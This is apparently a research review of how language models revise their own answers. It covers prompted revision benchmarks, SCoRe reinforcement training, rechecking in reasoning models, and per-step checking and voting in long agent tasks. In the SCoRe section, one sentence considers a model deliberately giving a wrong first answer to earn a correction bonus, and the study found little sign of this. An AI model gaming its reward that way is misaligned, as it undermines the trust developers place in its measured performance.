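Qwen2.5-72B got only 41% of the arithmetic problems right at first, although the much older GPT-3.5 had scored 76% on the same 1,319 problems in Huang and colleagues' test. Something in the setup probably lowered the first scores, and one likely cause is the limit on output length. In one ordinary run the limit was 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left little room to work through a problem. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17%, so its gain of 25.5 points may partly come from a second attempt at problems it had no proper chance to solve the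 first time. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, such a gain isn't evidence that the model can improve on its best answer.

On Corr2Cause, three models started at exactly 84.77%, and two of them stayed there after revision. Most likely, all three gave the same answer to every question, and that answer is right 84.77% of the time. No model beat that score by more than about half a point, before or after revision. When Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56% to 84%, it may have moved towards the more common answer without reasoning any better about causes. Counting its yes and no answers would show whether it did.

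Zhang acknowledges other weaknesses in the data. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model trained to reason at length, hit a limit of 1,024 tokens on 650 of its 1,319 first attempts at arithmetic and 546 of its second attempts. The software then asked for a final answer even though the reasoning was unfinished. The model corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 correct answers wrong, but in many of those cases both attempts had been cut off, so the changes are weak evidence of what it would do if it could finish.

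The runs also followed different procedures. In some, the model had to give a new answer. In others, it had to decide whether to keep or change the old one, or could reason at length before having to give a short answer. Zhang could recheck individual answers for only two of the 82 cases. In one earlier set of results, revision cut Llama-3.1-70B's arithmetic accuracy from about 35.5% to 8.3%, but in the main set, the same model's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 36.1%. The records do not explain the difference, which is a good reason not to rely on any single row.

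### Five ways to ask

Zhang's experiment with five revision prompts avoids one of these problems, because each of the 11 models revised the same BoolQ answers under every prompt. The neutral prompt, which did the least harm, was an instruction to change the answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. The two prompts that encouraged switching allowed a change if the earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness.

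Surprisingly, the two prompts that encouraged the model to keep its answer lowered accuracy more than the neutral one did. If a model could follow an instruction to be cautious, the prompt that most strongly encouraged it to keep its answer should have nearly eliminated the loss. The results don't include margins of error, so the ranking of the prompts could change in another run.

Zhang also measured the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the correct answer before and after revision. This probability often fell, which suggests that reconsidering weakened the model's support for right answers in these cases and that the losses were not just formatting errors.

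It is hard for revision to raise accuracy on BoolQ because models in the main panel started at 78% to 91%, so they had several right answers to lose for every wrong one to fix. We can't tell from the prompt experiment whether the same wording would lower accuracy on a task where models start out mostly wrong.

### Why checkable answers help

Stav and colleagues chose tasks on which they thought a second pass might work. They tested five models on seven sets of tasks, and accuracy or game scores rose in 31 of the 35 combinations. The gain was statistically significant in 19 of those.

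SAT puzzles produced the clearest gains. Accuracy rose from 35% to 65% for Mistral Large, from 61% to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and from 79% to 93% for DeepSeek V3.1. Solving a large SAT puzzle can take a lot of searching, but checking a proposed solution only requires testing each condition. Suppose the conditions are "A or not B", "B or C" and "not A or not C", and a model proposes that A is true, B is false and C is true. The first two conditions hold and the third fails, so the check reveals both that the answer is wrong and which condition it breaks. Making B true and C false satisfies all three.

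The same check also protects right answers, because a model that finds every condition met has no reason to change its answer. Across the five models, revision made between 0% and 6% of right puzzle answers wrong, compared with between 27% and 77% of right answers to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

Kamoi and colleagues had already identified tasks like this as exceptions to their pessimistic conclusion. One is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24 and anyone can check the total. Another is listing politicians born in New York. A model may find it hard to judge the whole list, but it can check each person's birthplace separately. The researchers caution that many real tasks can't be split up this easily. In Communications of the ACM, Kamoi describes error detection as the bottleneck, since a model has to find a mistake before it can fix it.

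To see whether the pattern held more widely, Stav and colleagues looked at 23 kinds of question in BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated how easy each kind was to check and how much reasoning it took. Revision helped more on questions that were rated easier to check or as needing more reasoning. The correlation with the average gain was 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly.

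| Kind of question | Ease of checking (out of 100) | Reasoning needed (out of 100) | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (logic grids) | 36 | 97 | +16.2 points |
| Time arithmetic | 66 | 60 | +12.7 points |
| Object counting | 70 | 34 | +10.1 points |
| Dyck languages (matching brackets) | 83 | 66 | +3.1 points |
| Geometric shapes | 32 | 90 | −2.1 points |
| Movie recommendation | 8 | 12 | −4.3 points |

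There are substantial exceptions to this pattern. Bracket matching was rated easiest to check but gained only three points, while zebra puzzles gained the most despite a fairly low rating. The ratings also come from language models, which might all misjudge what is easy to check in the same way. The ratings are more useful for identifying poor candidates for revision, such as movie recommendations, than for predicting how large a gain will be.

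Some of the improvement may not come from checking. The review prompt for SAT puzzles included an instruction to go through the conditions one by one, which the first prompt lacked. Stav and colleagues were careful not to add new facts about the task, but the same instruction in the first prompt might have produced part of the gain. They also didn't compare revision with a fresh attempt or a majority vote, so some of the gain could come from the extra computing.

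On Humanity's Last Exam, revision looked more like retaking the test than correcting it. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 22 of 200 questions correctly, and only five of those answers were still right after revision. Its score still rose to 27 because it got 22 of the other 178 questions right the second time.

### Do stronger models correct fewer of their errors?

Li claims that more accurate models correct a smaller share of their own errors, and calls this the "accuracy-correction paradox". The claim rests largely on DeepSeek-Chat, which corrected only five of its 30 errors. If its true correction rate were the same as that of the other two models combined, it would correct about eight on average, and would correct five or fewer by chance about one time in eight.

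Li also tested whether the models could recognise their errors. GPT-3.5 labelled 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong, and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%. Li showed the models only wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%. When asked to verify and fix its wrong solutions, Claude corrected 43, although it had recognised only 15 as wrong in the separate test. It may have fixed some errors by solving the problem again, without identifying them.

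In the paper's results, DeepSeek corrected five errors without a hint about where the error lay and eight with one, although the paper says these hints hurt all three models. With only 30 errors, that difference may also be noise.

Stav and colleagues' results allow a broader test of Li's claim. The table shows the share of wrong answers each model corrected, then the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones, both calculated from their published outcomes. "Gemini Pro" is Gemini 3 Pro Preview, except on Humanity's Last Exam, where it is Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini Pro had the highest initial accuracy on all four tests.

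| Model | SAT puzzles | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% / 6% | 15% / 24% | 12% / 35% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% / 0% | 14% / 24% | 20% / 38% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% / <1% | 22% / 7% | 11% / 8% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% / <1% | 24% / 25% | 27% / 23% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% / 0% | 9% / <1% | 25% / 3% | 16% / 27% |

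Li's pattern appears in only one column, the open-answer BBEH questions, where Gemini Pro repaired the smallest share of its errors. It repaired all of its errors on the SAT puzzles, though it made only seven, and ranked near the middle or top on the other two tests. Among the other four models, the more accurate ones generally repaired a larger share of their errors.

Gemini Pro had the lowest corruption rate on every test, meaning it spoiled the smallest share of its right answers, though it tied with Claude on the puzzles. Li's experiment could not have found this, because it retested only wrong answers. When starting accuracy is high, spoiling fewer right answers matters more than repairing a few extra errors.

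Other evidence also counts against a simple rule about model strength. In Zhang's arithmetic results, eight of the nine models that started above 70% accuracy improved, compared with eight of the 19 that started lower. However, seven of those nine were reasoning models, and length limits may have made a second attempt especially useful to them. Pan, of the University of Arizona, told Communications of the ACM that in some of his group's experiments, larger models were better at fixing their own mistakes and less biased towards their own output. Li's hypothesis that strong models make deeper errors may still be right for some tasks, but testing it would require far more than 30 errors.

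### How much of this applies to the newest models?

Most of the evidence comes from smaller or older models. Zhang left out commercial frontier models, and Li's January 2026 paper tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. The strongest model in Stav and colleagues' study was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but it became unavailable partway through, so they used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro for three of the seven test sets. Neither Zhang nor Stav and colleagues tested the flagship models of late 2026.

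In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested eight leading models of the previous year, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a more open-ended task. The models had to write trick questions, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is five. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and the models could not copy questions from existing tests.

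Only 59 of the 256 first attempts met the rules. After the models reflected on their failures and tried again, the average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Most of that gain could have come from retrying alone, since retrying every failed question with the same 23% chance of success would have brought the share to roughly 41%. Of 120 failures that the researchers sorted by type, 97 were followed by the same type of fault on the next attempt. Models marketed for their reasoning ability gained no more than the others.

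This was an easier test for self-correction than revising everything, because the models retried only the failures that three AI judges had picked out and so could not spoil a valid question. Human reviewers agreed only moderately with the judges, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The more recent *SIRIS* results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models are also mixed, with a clear gain for Sol and almost none for Terra. Models that already do well may have little left to gain. On the open-answer BBEH questions, revision raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score from 80.9% to 82.3%, but it took three model calls per question instead of one.

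## What changes when a model is trained to check itself as it reasons?

Prompting relies on the revision skill a model already has, while training can change how often it fixes wrong answers and spoils right ones. In one well-documented case, training helped mainly by teaching the model to leave right answers alone. Reasoning models, which recheck their work without being asked, gain a few points of accuracy from checks that take up a large part of their output.

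### Why copying corrections falls short

A straightforward way to teach a model to correct itself is to train it on examples in which a wrong answer is followed by a right one. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, before developing an alternative called SCoRe. The model solved each math problem, then was told that its solution might contain an error and that it should rewrite it. The table shows the results on 500 test problems, converted from percentages to counts.

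| Training | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 263 | 23 | 79 | 207 |
| Imitating the model's successful corrections | 277 | 27 | 98 | 206 |
| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 268 | 13 | 11 | 270 |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 262 | 27 | 18 | 271 |
| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 275 | 0 | 0 | 275 |
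| SCoRe | 300 | 29 | 7 | 322 |

Training a model to imitate successful corrections increased the number of correct answers that revision broke from 79 to 98. Every training example started with a wrong answer, so the model never saw a case where it should change nothing. Adding such cases reduced the broken answers to 11 but also halved the fixes. In the paired version, adding them stopped revision from fixing or breaking any answers.

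Kumar and colleagues call this last result behavior collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then barely edit it. They also blame distribution shift. The training examples contain the original model's mistakes, but the trained model makes different ones. In a programming test, imitation raised another Gemini model's success rate at repairing someone else's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the same model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

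### How SCoRe rewards revision

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This deals with distribution shift, because the model practices on the mistakes it currently makes. It doesn't prevent collapse, because a model can score equally well by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a model over two attempts at each problem, both answers improved, but the second answer's advantage over the first did not grow.

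SCoRe therefore splits the training into two stages:

- Stage one rewards the second answer only. A penalty keeps the first answers close to the original model's, so the model has to earn its reward by revising well.
- Stage two rewards both answers, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It adds a bonus of α × (second reward − first reward), where α (alpha) is a positive number, ideally above 1.

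The table shows the total reward for each outcome, taking α = 2 as an illustration.

| First answer → second answer | Total without bonus | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 3 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |

Without the bonus, fixing a wrong answer and breaking a right one earn the same total reward. With it, breaking a right answer earns the least. The results show little sign that the model gets its first answer wrong on purpose and then fixes it, even though this might earn the most, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

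After revision, the SCoRe model had 115 more right answers than the untrained one. Of these, 37 came from better first answers, 72 from breaking fewer right answers and six from fixing more wrong ones. The corruption rate fell from 30% to 2.3%, while the correction rate rose from about 10% to 14.5%. On programming problems, fixing more wrong answers contributed more than breaking fewer right ones. The share of problems that revision fixed rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the share it broke fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

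The evidence for the individual parts of SCoRe is weaker than the evidence for the whole. Revision gained 4.4 points with the full method, 2.6 without the bonus and 2.2 without stage one, so removing either part reduced the gain by about ten problems in 500.

SCoRe also improved on majority voting alone, which had beaten debate between copies of GPT-3.5 in Huang and colleagues' test. With 32 solutions per problem, voting over independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 attempts, each revised once before the vote, raised it by 10.5 points. SCoRe needs an answer key only during training. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for a single round of revision and warn that further rounds may work less well.

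### How reasoning models came to recheck

SCoRe's model revises when instructed to, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 recheck unprompted, within the chain of thought they write before their final answer. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a chain that goes wrong and recovers gets the same reward as one that was right throughout, so the model can learn to recheck without anyone writing examples of it. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such a reward may also encourage repeated checking. An extra check can raise the score, lowers it only if it makes a correct answer wrong, and brings no penalty for length.

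Other models learn to recheck by imitating chains that reasoning models wrote. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "However" in training data. The median example contained none of these words in several ordinary instruction datasets. In two large collections of reasoning chains, the median example contained 30 and 170 of them, respectively.

### Missing an error in one's own text

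Tsui used these counts to help explain the "blind spot" that models have for their own errors. The experiment planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer, then let the model continue. If a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, for example, a model would object, but it could let the same statement stand as its own. Tsui defined the blind spot as:

1 − (accuracy after its own error)/(accuracy after the user's error)

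Models without reasoning training reached the right answer 64.5% less often, on average, when an error was in their own text than when the same error came from elsewhere. Lack of knowledge can't explain this gap, because the error is identical in both cases. Reasoning models showed little or no gap.

Adding the single word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. It brought several ordinary models close to their reasoning counterparts:

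| Ordinary model | Right after its own error | Right after "Wait" | Right with reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

This result doesn't justify adding "Wait" to everything. Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the scores don't measure how often the word would lead a model to abandon a right answer. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than natural ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and missed, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats that as a lower bound on what models could have caught in their own work, and cautions that the 64.5% doesn't estimate failures in ordinary use.

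Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate 5,306 reasoning chains, nearly all on subjects other than math, and its blind spot on the math tests shrank by 76%. Kumar and colleagues found that imitation taught very little correction. It helps reconcile these findings that Tsui's model had to react to a planted error, while Kumar's had to find mistakes it had just made. A model can learn to reconsider its text more readily without getting much better at recognizing its own mistakes.

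### What happens after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what rechecking achieves, using 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of math problems. Another language model marked every line that offered a possible final answer, and human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of these marks. The researchers counted everything after the first marked line as reflection and compared the first answer with the final one.

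Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. More than 90% of the rechecks ended with the same answer or another correct one, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The models rechecked more on easier problems. On the harder sets, they took longer to reach a first answer and proposed fewer answers after it.

These figures leave out corrections a model makes before it proposes any answer, because those count toward the accuracy of its first answer. The study therefore measures the value of rechecking a finished solution, which is probably lower than the value of all the checking the model does as it reasons.

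### What reflective training data teaches

Kang and colleagues then tested whether training on chains with more reflection makes a model better at correcting itself. They took chains that had reached the same right answer more than six times and built training sets by cutting them off at different points, from the answer's first appearance to its sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the shortest chains covered more questions (6,754) than the one with the longest (3,405).

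Models trained on the longest chains scored about four points higher on average, despite seeing half as many questions. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the improvement and later reflection for 0.3. The models also wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per problem. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models, raising first-answer accuracy by 7.7 and 4.6 points and the gain from reflection by 0.1 and 0.3.

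Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective chains show a model several ways to solve the same problem. Another possibility is that the model learns to catch mistakes earlier, which would also improve its first answers. Tsui's results make this plausible, but neither study tested it directly.

Training the models on more successful corrections did not help. Kang and colleagues built five training sets in which between 0% and 100% of the chains contained a wrong answer that the model later fixed. The best and worst models differed by only 1.7 points, and their chance of replacing a wrong answer with a right one did not rise with the share of corrections. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' results from imitation training, although in Kang and colleagues' data even the chains without corrections contained plenty of rechecking.

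### When an early guess triggers rechecking

Dang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for needless rechecks. They argue that a model makes a quick guess as soon as it reads a question, and keeps rechecking when its reasoning disagrees with that guess. When asked how many times "r" appears in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 tended towards a guess of two. It correctly counted three, but then began rechecking the count.

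To measure the guesses, the researchers made each model skip its reasoning and answer immediately, 64 times per question. They then let it reason normally and split the questions into two halves by how far the guesses were from the reasoned answer. For three models on letter counting, logic puzzles and competition math, reasoning was 21% to 43% longer in the half where the guesses differed more from the reasoned answer. The models took about as long to reach a first answer in both halves and the extra length came afterwards, which suggests that harder questions don't explain the difference.

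In another test, the researchers deleted the question from the model's input as soon as it had produced an answer. The reasoning after that point shrank by 31% to 53%, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, the model solved 14 instead of 11, partly because it no longer got stuck repeating itself, though a difference that small could be chance. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of removing the guess, because a model that can't reread the question can't check whether it has answered it.

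Dang and colleagues tested this more directly by changing a model's guesses. They trained it on statements that gave wrong answers to letter-counting questions it had previously guessed well. Its reasoning on those questions was 28% longer than after training on unrelated wrong statements, and its accuracy was 83.4% instead of 89.5%. Training on right answers to questions it had guessed badly made its reasoning 31% shorter.

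On hard problems, a model's early guesses are nearly always wrong, so conflict with a guess is a poor reason to doubt an answer. DeepSeek-R1's guesses were right on 3.3% of problems from AIME 2024, and its reasoned answers on 76.7%. But early guesses can't fully explain why models recheck their answers. If they did, one would expect the most rechecking on the hardest problems, where Kang and colleagues found the least.

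Existing methods for shortening chains did not remove the effect. One made the letter-counting chains much shorter overall, but conflict with the guess then lengthened them by 46% instead of 31%. Another did well on letter counting but lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 63.3% to 50.0%.

### Deleting words while writing

Models can also recheck single words. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) trained small language models to write with a cursor that can insert a token, move, delete the token to its left, or stop. For 5% of the tokens in the self-correction training, the model saw a wrong token from nearby in the same text, then a deletion, then the right token. Diab excluded the wrong tokens from the training target, so the model learned to delete mistakes without learning to make them.

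Diab then planted tokens as if the model had just typed them and measured the probability that it would delete them next:

| Planted token | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|
| Repeat of the previous token | 85–87% |
| Token from nearby text | 51–53% |
| Random token | 14–19% |
| Plausible but wrong token | 5% |
| Correct token | 4% |

The models were good at catching repeated tokens, but they deleted plausible mistakes about as often as correct tokens. A wrong token that fits the sentence contains few signs of an error for the model to detect, and readers are also most likely to miss mistakes of this kind.

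Even so, the finished texts were no less repetitive. Diab calls deletion a "local skill". All but 15 of 68,526 deletions removed the token the model had just typed. Long texts often repeat a phrase from several sentences earlier, and a one-token backspace is badly suited to removing that kind of repetition. Reinforcement learning did reduce repetition, using a reward that penalized repeated four-token sequences anywhere in the new text.

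In free writing, one of the smaller models deleted about 33 tokens for every 1,000 in its output. This is close to the 4% deletion rate for correct tokens in the test with planted errors, so many of these deletions may have been unnecessary. However, the deleted tokens were much less probable than the kept ones, and about 70% of the replacements were more probable than the tokens they replaced. These models have at most 300 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and larger ones might catch subtler mistakes.

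### What rechecking costs

A long chain of confirmations might still be worth writing if it occasionally corrects a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues tested this by training a small model to monitor Qwen3-8B's reasoning and stop it at the first answer. The last column below shows the tokens saved per right answer lost, which is roughly how many tokens of rechecking it took to correct each answer.

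| Test | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy when stopped at first answer | Tokens saved per problem | Tokens saved per right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 (easiest) | 97.4% | 94.4% | 2,843 | 95,000 |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 4,847 | 162,000 |
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 5,445 | 130,000 |
| Olympiad Bench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 4,154 | 126,000 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 5,334 | 92,000 |

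Stopping early reduced accuracy most on AIME 2025, by 5.8 points, which supports the argument that rechecking is most useful on hard problems. However, each extra correct answer from rechecking took about as much reasoning there as on Math500, because chains on hard problems are longer. Stopping early also hurt accuracy on Math500, the easier set, where the share of wrong answers rose from 2.6% to 5.6%.

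At these rates, each additional right answer takes as many tokens as six to eleven complete solutions of average length. That may be worthwhile for a proof that someone will build on, but not for a homework hint. The comparison also doesn't show whether using the same tokens for fresh attempts followed by a vote would work better.

Ideally, a model would recheck only the problems that need it. Kang and colleagues trained a second small model to predict from the question which problems those were, then allowed up to three answers on them and one on the rest. Across the five tests, this saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, while always stopping at the first answer saved 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. On AIME 2025, accuracy still fell by five points, so the second model missed many of the problems where rechecking mattered most.

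Training the solver itself to decide what to change and when to stop may work better, at least on puzzles. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (Kornhardt, Chemseddine and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system that fills in a whole puzzle over several rounds. Like SCoRe, it trains on its own mistakes. In each round it gives every position a confidence score and uses that score to decide whether to write a value there or leave it blank. It can also erase earlier entries. It estimates how much of the solution is right and stops when that estimate is high enough.

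The system solved 95.2% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles by combining ten runs, while the best competing method on the same type of network solved 68.8%. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, it solved 93.8% with a single run of about seven steps on average, while a standard version solved 87.5% in 100 steps. Rechecking made the system more accurate and faster, but it learned when to stop from puzzles with known solutions, where training could measure exactly how much of each attempt was right.

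## Does checking every step help on long tasks?

The best argument for checking every step comes from long tasks, where small errors compound. An agent editing a large program may take hundreds of steps, so an error rate that looks excellent on single questions can make most of its runs fail. Checking each step can prevent this, but every check can also introduce an error into a step that was correct.

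### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. Now add a check after every step that repairs 80% of the wrong steps and spoils 0.1% of the right ones. The chance that a step ends up right becomes:

(0.99 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.80) = 0.99701

The agent now completes about 74% of its 100-step tasks. If the check instead spoils 1% of correct steps, each step ends up correct 98.81% of the time, and the agent completes only about 30% of its tasks, fewer than it would without checking.

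| Steps in the task | No checks | Checks that spoil 0.1% of right steps | Checks that spoil 1% of right steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 97% | 89% |
| 100 | 37% | 74% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 5% | 0.0006% |

With 99 right steps for every wrong one, the second-pass check breaks even if it spoils about 0.8% of right steps, or one in 124. At this error rate, a checker that wrongly flags just 1% of right steps raises more false alarms than true ones.

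The calculation assumes that all steps are equally risky, that errors occur independently and that any error makes the whole task fail. Real tasks can break all three assumptions. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports on 2,620 agent runs in which people marked every step as right or wrong. After a wrong step, the next step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how one error can lead to others. For example, an agent leaves out a filter when building a table, and later steps reuse the table as if it were correct.

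If 1% is the chance of making a first mistake, these inherited errors don't affect the 36.6% figure, because the task has already failed by the time they occur. But an error rate estimated by averaging over whole runs includes them, so it makes long tasks look less likely to succeed than they are.

Inherited errors also strengthen the case for checking early, since one repair can prevent several later mistakes. Finding the original mistake afterwards gets harder as runs get longer. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the steps of agents that use tools. On the longest quarter of runs, the models' accuracy fell more at finding the first error than at judging individual steps.

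### Voting on a million moves

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that applied error correction at every step of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them without an error.

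For each move, it works like this:

- The system asks GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for one move and the resulting position. The model sees the strategy, the previous move and the current position, but no earlier history.
- It asks the same question several times in separate calls.
- It throws away any answer that runs past 750 tokens or has the wrong format, since such answers are more often wrong.
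- It counts identical answers and keeps asking until one leads every other by k votes. In this experiment k was 3.
- It passes the winning position on to the next step.

MAKER doesn't need an error signal, because it never has to decide whether a particular move is wrong or ask the model to revise one. A random error loses the vote, and discarding a good answer by mistake only means making one more call.

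If the model gives the right answer with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins the vote with probability:

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table applies this to a model that gets 1% of moves wrong.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that the vote picks a wrong move | Success over 100 moves | Success over 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 36.6% | practically zero |
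| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 99.0% | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong choice about 99 times rarer, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves. A lead of three votes was enough for Meyerson and colleagues because GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was well below 1%.

Each move takes about k/(2p − 1) calls on average, plus replacements for discarded answers. A lead of three takes at least three calls, so the whole puzzle needed more than 3.1 million. Most moves needed only the minimum, though one took 18 rounds. At this scale the price of each call matters, and Meyerson and colleagues estimated that their choice of model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

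Voting is affordable only because the steps are tiny. If one call made many moves, two answers would match only if every move matched, so the system would waste most of its samples. By the researchers' cost formula, with a 1% error rate and the same lead, giving each call 100 moves multiplies the total cost by about 2.7, and giving it 1,000 moves multiplies the cost by about 23,000.

Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one at every step. Suppose a model gets one move wrong 60% of the time, always in the same way. A single answer is right 40% of the time, but voting until one answer leads by three picks the right move only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead makes this worse.

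Even on this puzzle, errors weren't fully independent. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of such moves.

### When a few steps are hard

Voting handled a million easy moves, but Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, show that it can fail on fewer than 200 when some are hard. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a line. With 12 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 168 moves. The model made most of these moves almost perfectly but got a few wrong more than half the time, and extra votes could not correct those errors.

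The alternative, LEAD, first takes several votes on a move and accepts it if they all agree. If they disagree, the model plays out eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, and the system votes on what these longer attempts have in common. Looking ahead can reveal that a move leads to a contradiction. With LEAD, o4-mini solved the puzzle with up to 13 pieces a side, while treating every move separately failed beyond 11.

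Looking ahead slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on easy moves, so it makes sense to look ahead only when votes disagree. But votes can also agree on a mistake. If the model made the same mistake 95% of the time, 13 votes would all go to that mistake about half the time.

The researchers gave the model the winning strategy for both puzzles, and a short program could have solved either one. Much of what agents do, such as choosing how to restructure a program, has no single right next step to vote on. Other systems are therefore designed to detect faults as they happen.

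### Checking equations as the model writes them

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes software that checks a model's equations while the model keeps writing. As the model completes each equation, the software tests whether the two sides are equal, usually by substituting numbers for the variables. If they differ, it deletes everything after the faulty line and adds a note such as "Wait, the line above is not correct", with the two conflicting values. The model then has to find the correction itself. The software interrupts at most three times per question.

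The researchers tested three models on 2,700 symbolic math problems, five times each with and without the checks.

| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% |

The checks added only 6–7% to the length of the answers. Accuracy rose where the software interrupted and stayed about the same elsewhere. For Qwen3-30B, most of the gain came from problems that it solved on only some attempts, which fits a method that catches slips without teaching the model anything new.

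The software interrupted Qwen3-30B far more often than the model was wrong. Without checks, 37.6% of the model's answers were wrong, and the software would have flagged at most 72% of those, or 27% of all answers. It flagged more than half of all answers, so roughly half of the flagged ones must have been right. Some of these probably contained a mistake that the model later fixed. Others may have contained an equation that holds only under the problem's conditions, which the software ignores.

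Accuracy still rose, so the harm from these interruptions must have been smaller than the benefit from the others. A model that redoes a correct line can write the same line again. But the experiment didn't test inserting the same note at random points. Tsui found that the single word "Wait" can prompt a model to catch an error, so some of the gain may come from the interruption itself.

### Checking only the uncertain parts

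Most reasoning contains too few equations for a calculator to check. *Once-More* (Gao, Ng and Wang, 2026) uses a second copy of the model as the checker, but only on the passages where the first copy was least certain of its words, about a quarter of the total. If the checker rejects a passage, the model rewrites it using the checker's feedback. The software also lowers the probability of the words the model chose before, because a model that simply tries again often makes the same mistake. If the second attempt also fails, the system goes back to an earlier passage.

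Gao and colleagues varied how much text the model wrote before each possible check. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-14B on competition math, general reasoning and graduate-level science questions.

| Sentences per passage | AIME 2024 | LiveBench reasoning | GPQA science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6% | 52.3% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 52.3% | 56.1% |
| 32 | 30.0% | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| 128 | 26.7% | 45.3% | 50.0% |
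| No checks | 26.7% | 44.0% | 48.0% |

Checking every one to four sentences helped on all three tests, while checking very long passages achieved little. These results are direct evidence for checking early and often. A gain of ten percentage points on AIME is only about three problems, but the other two tests show a similar pattern.

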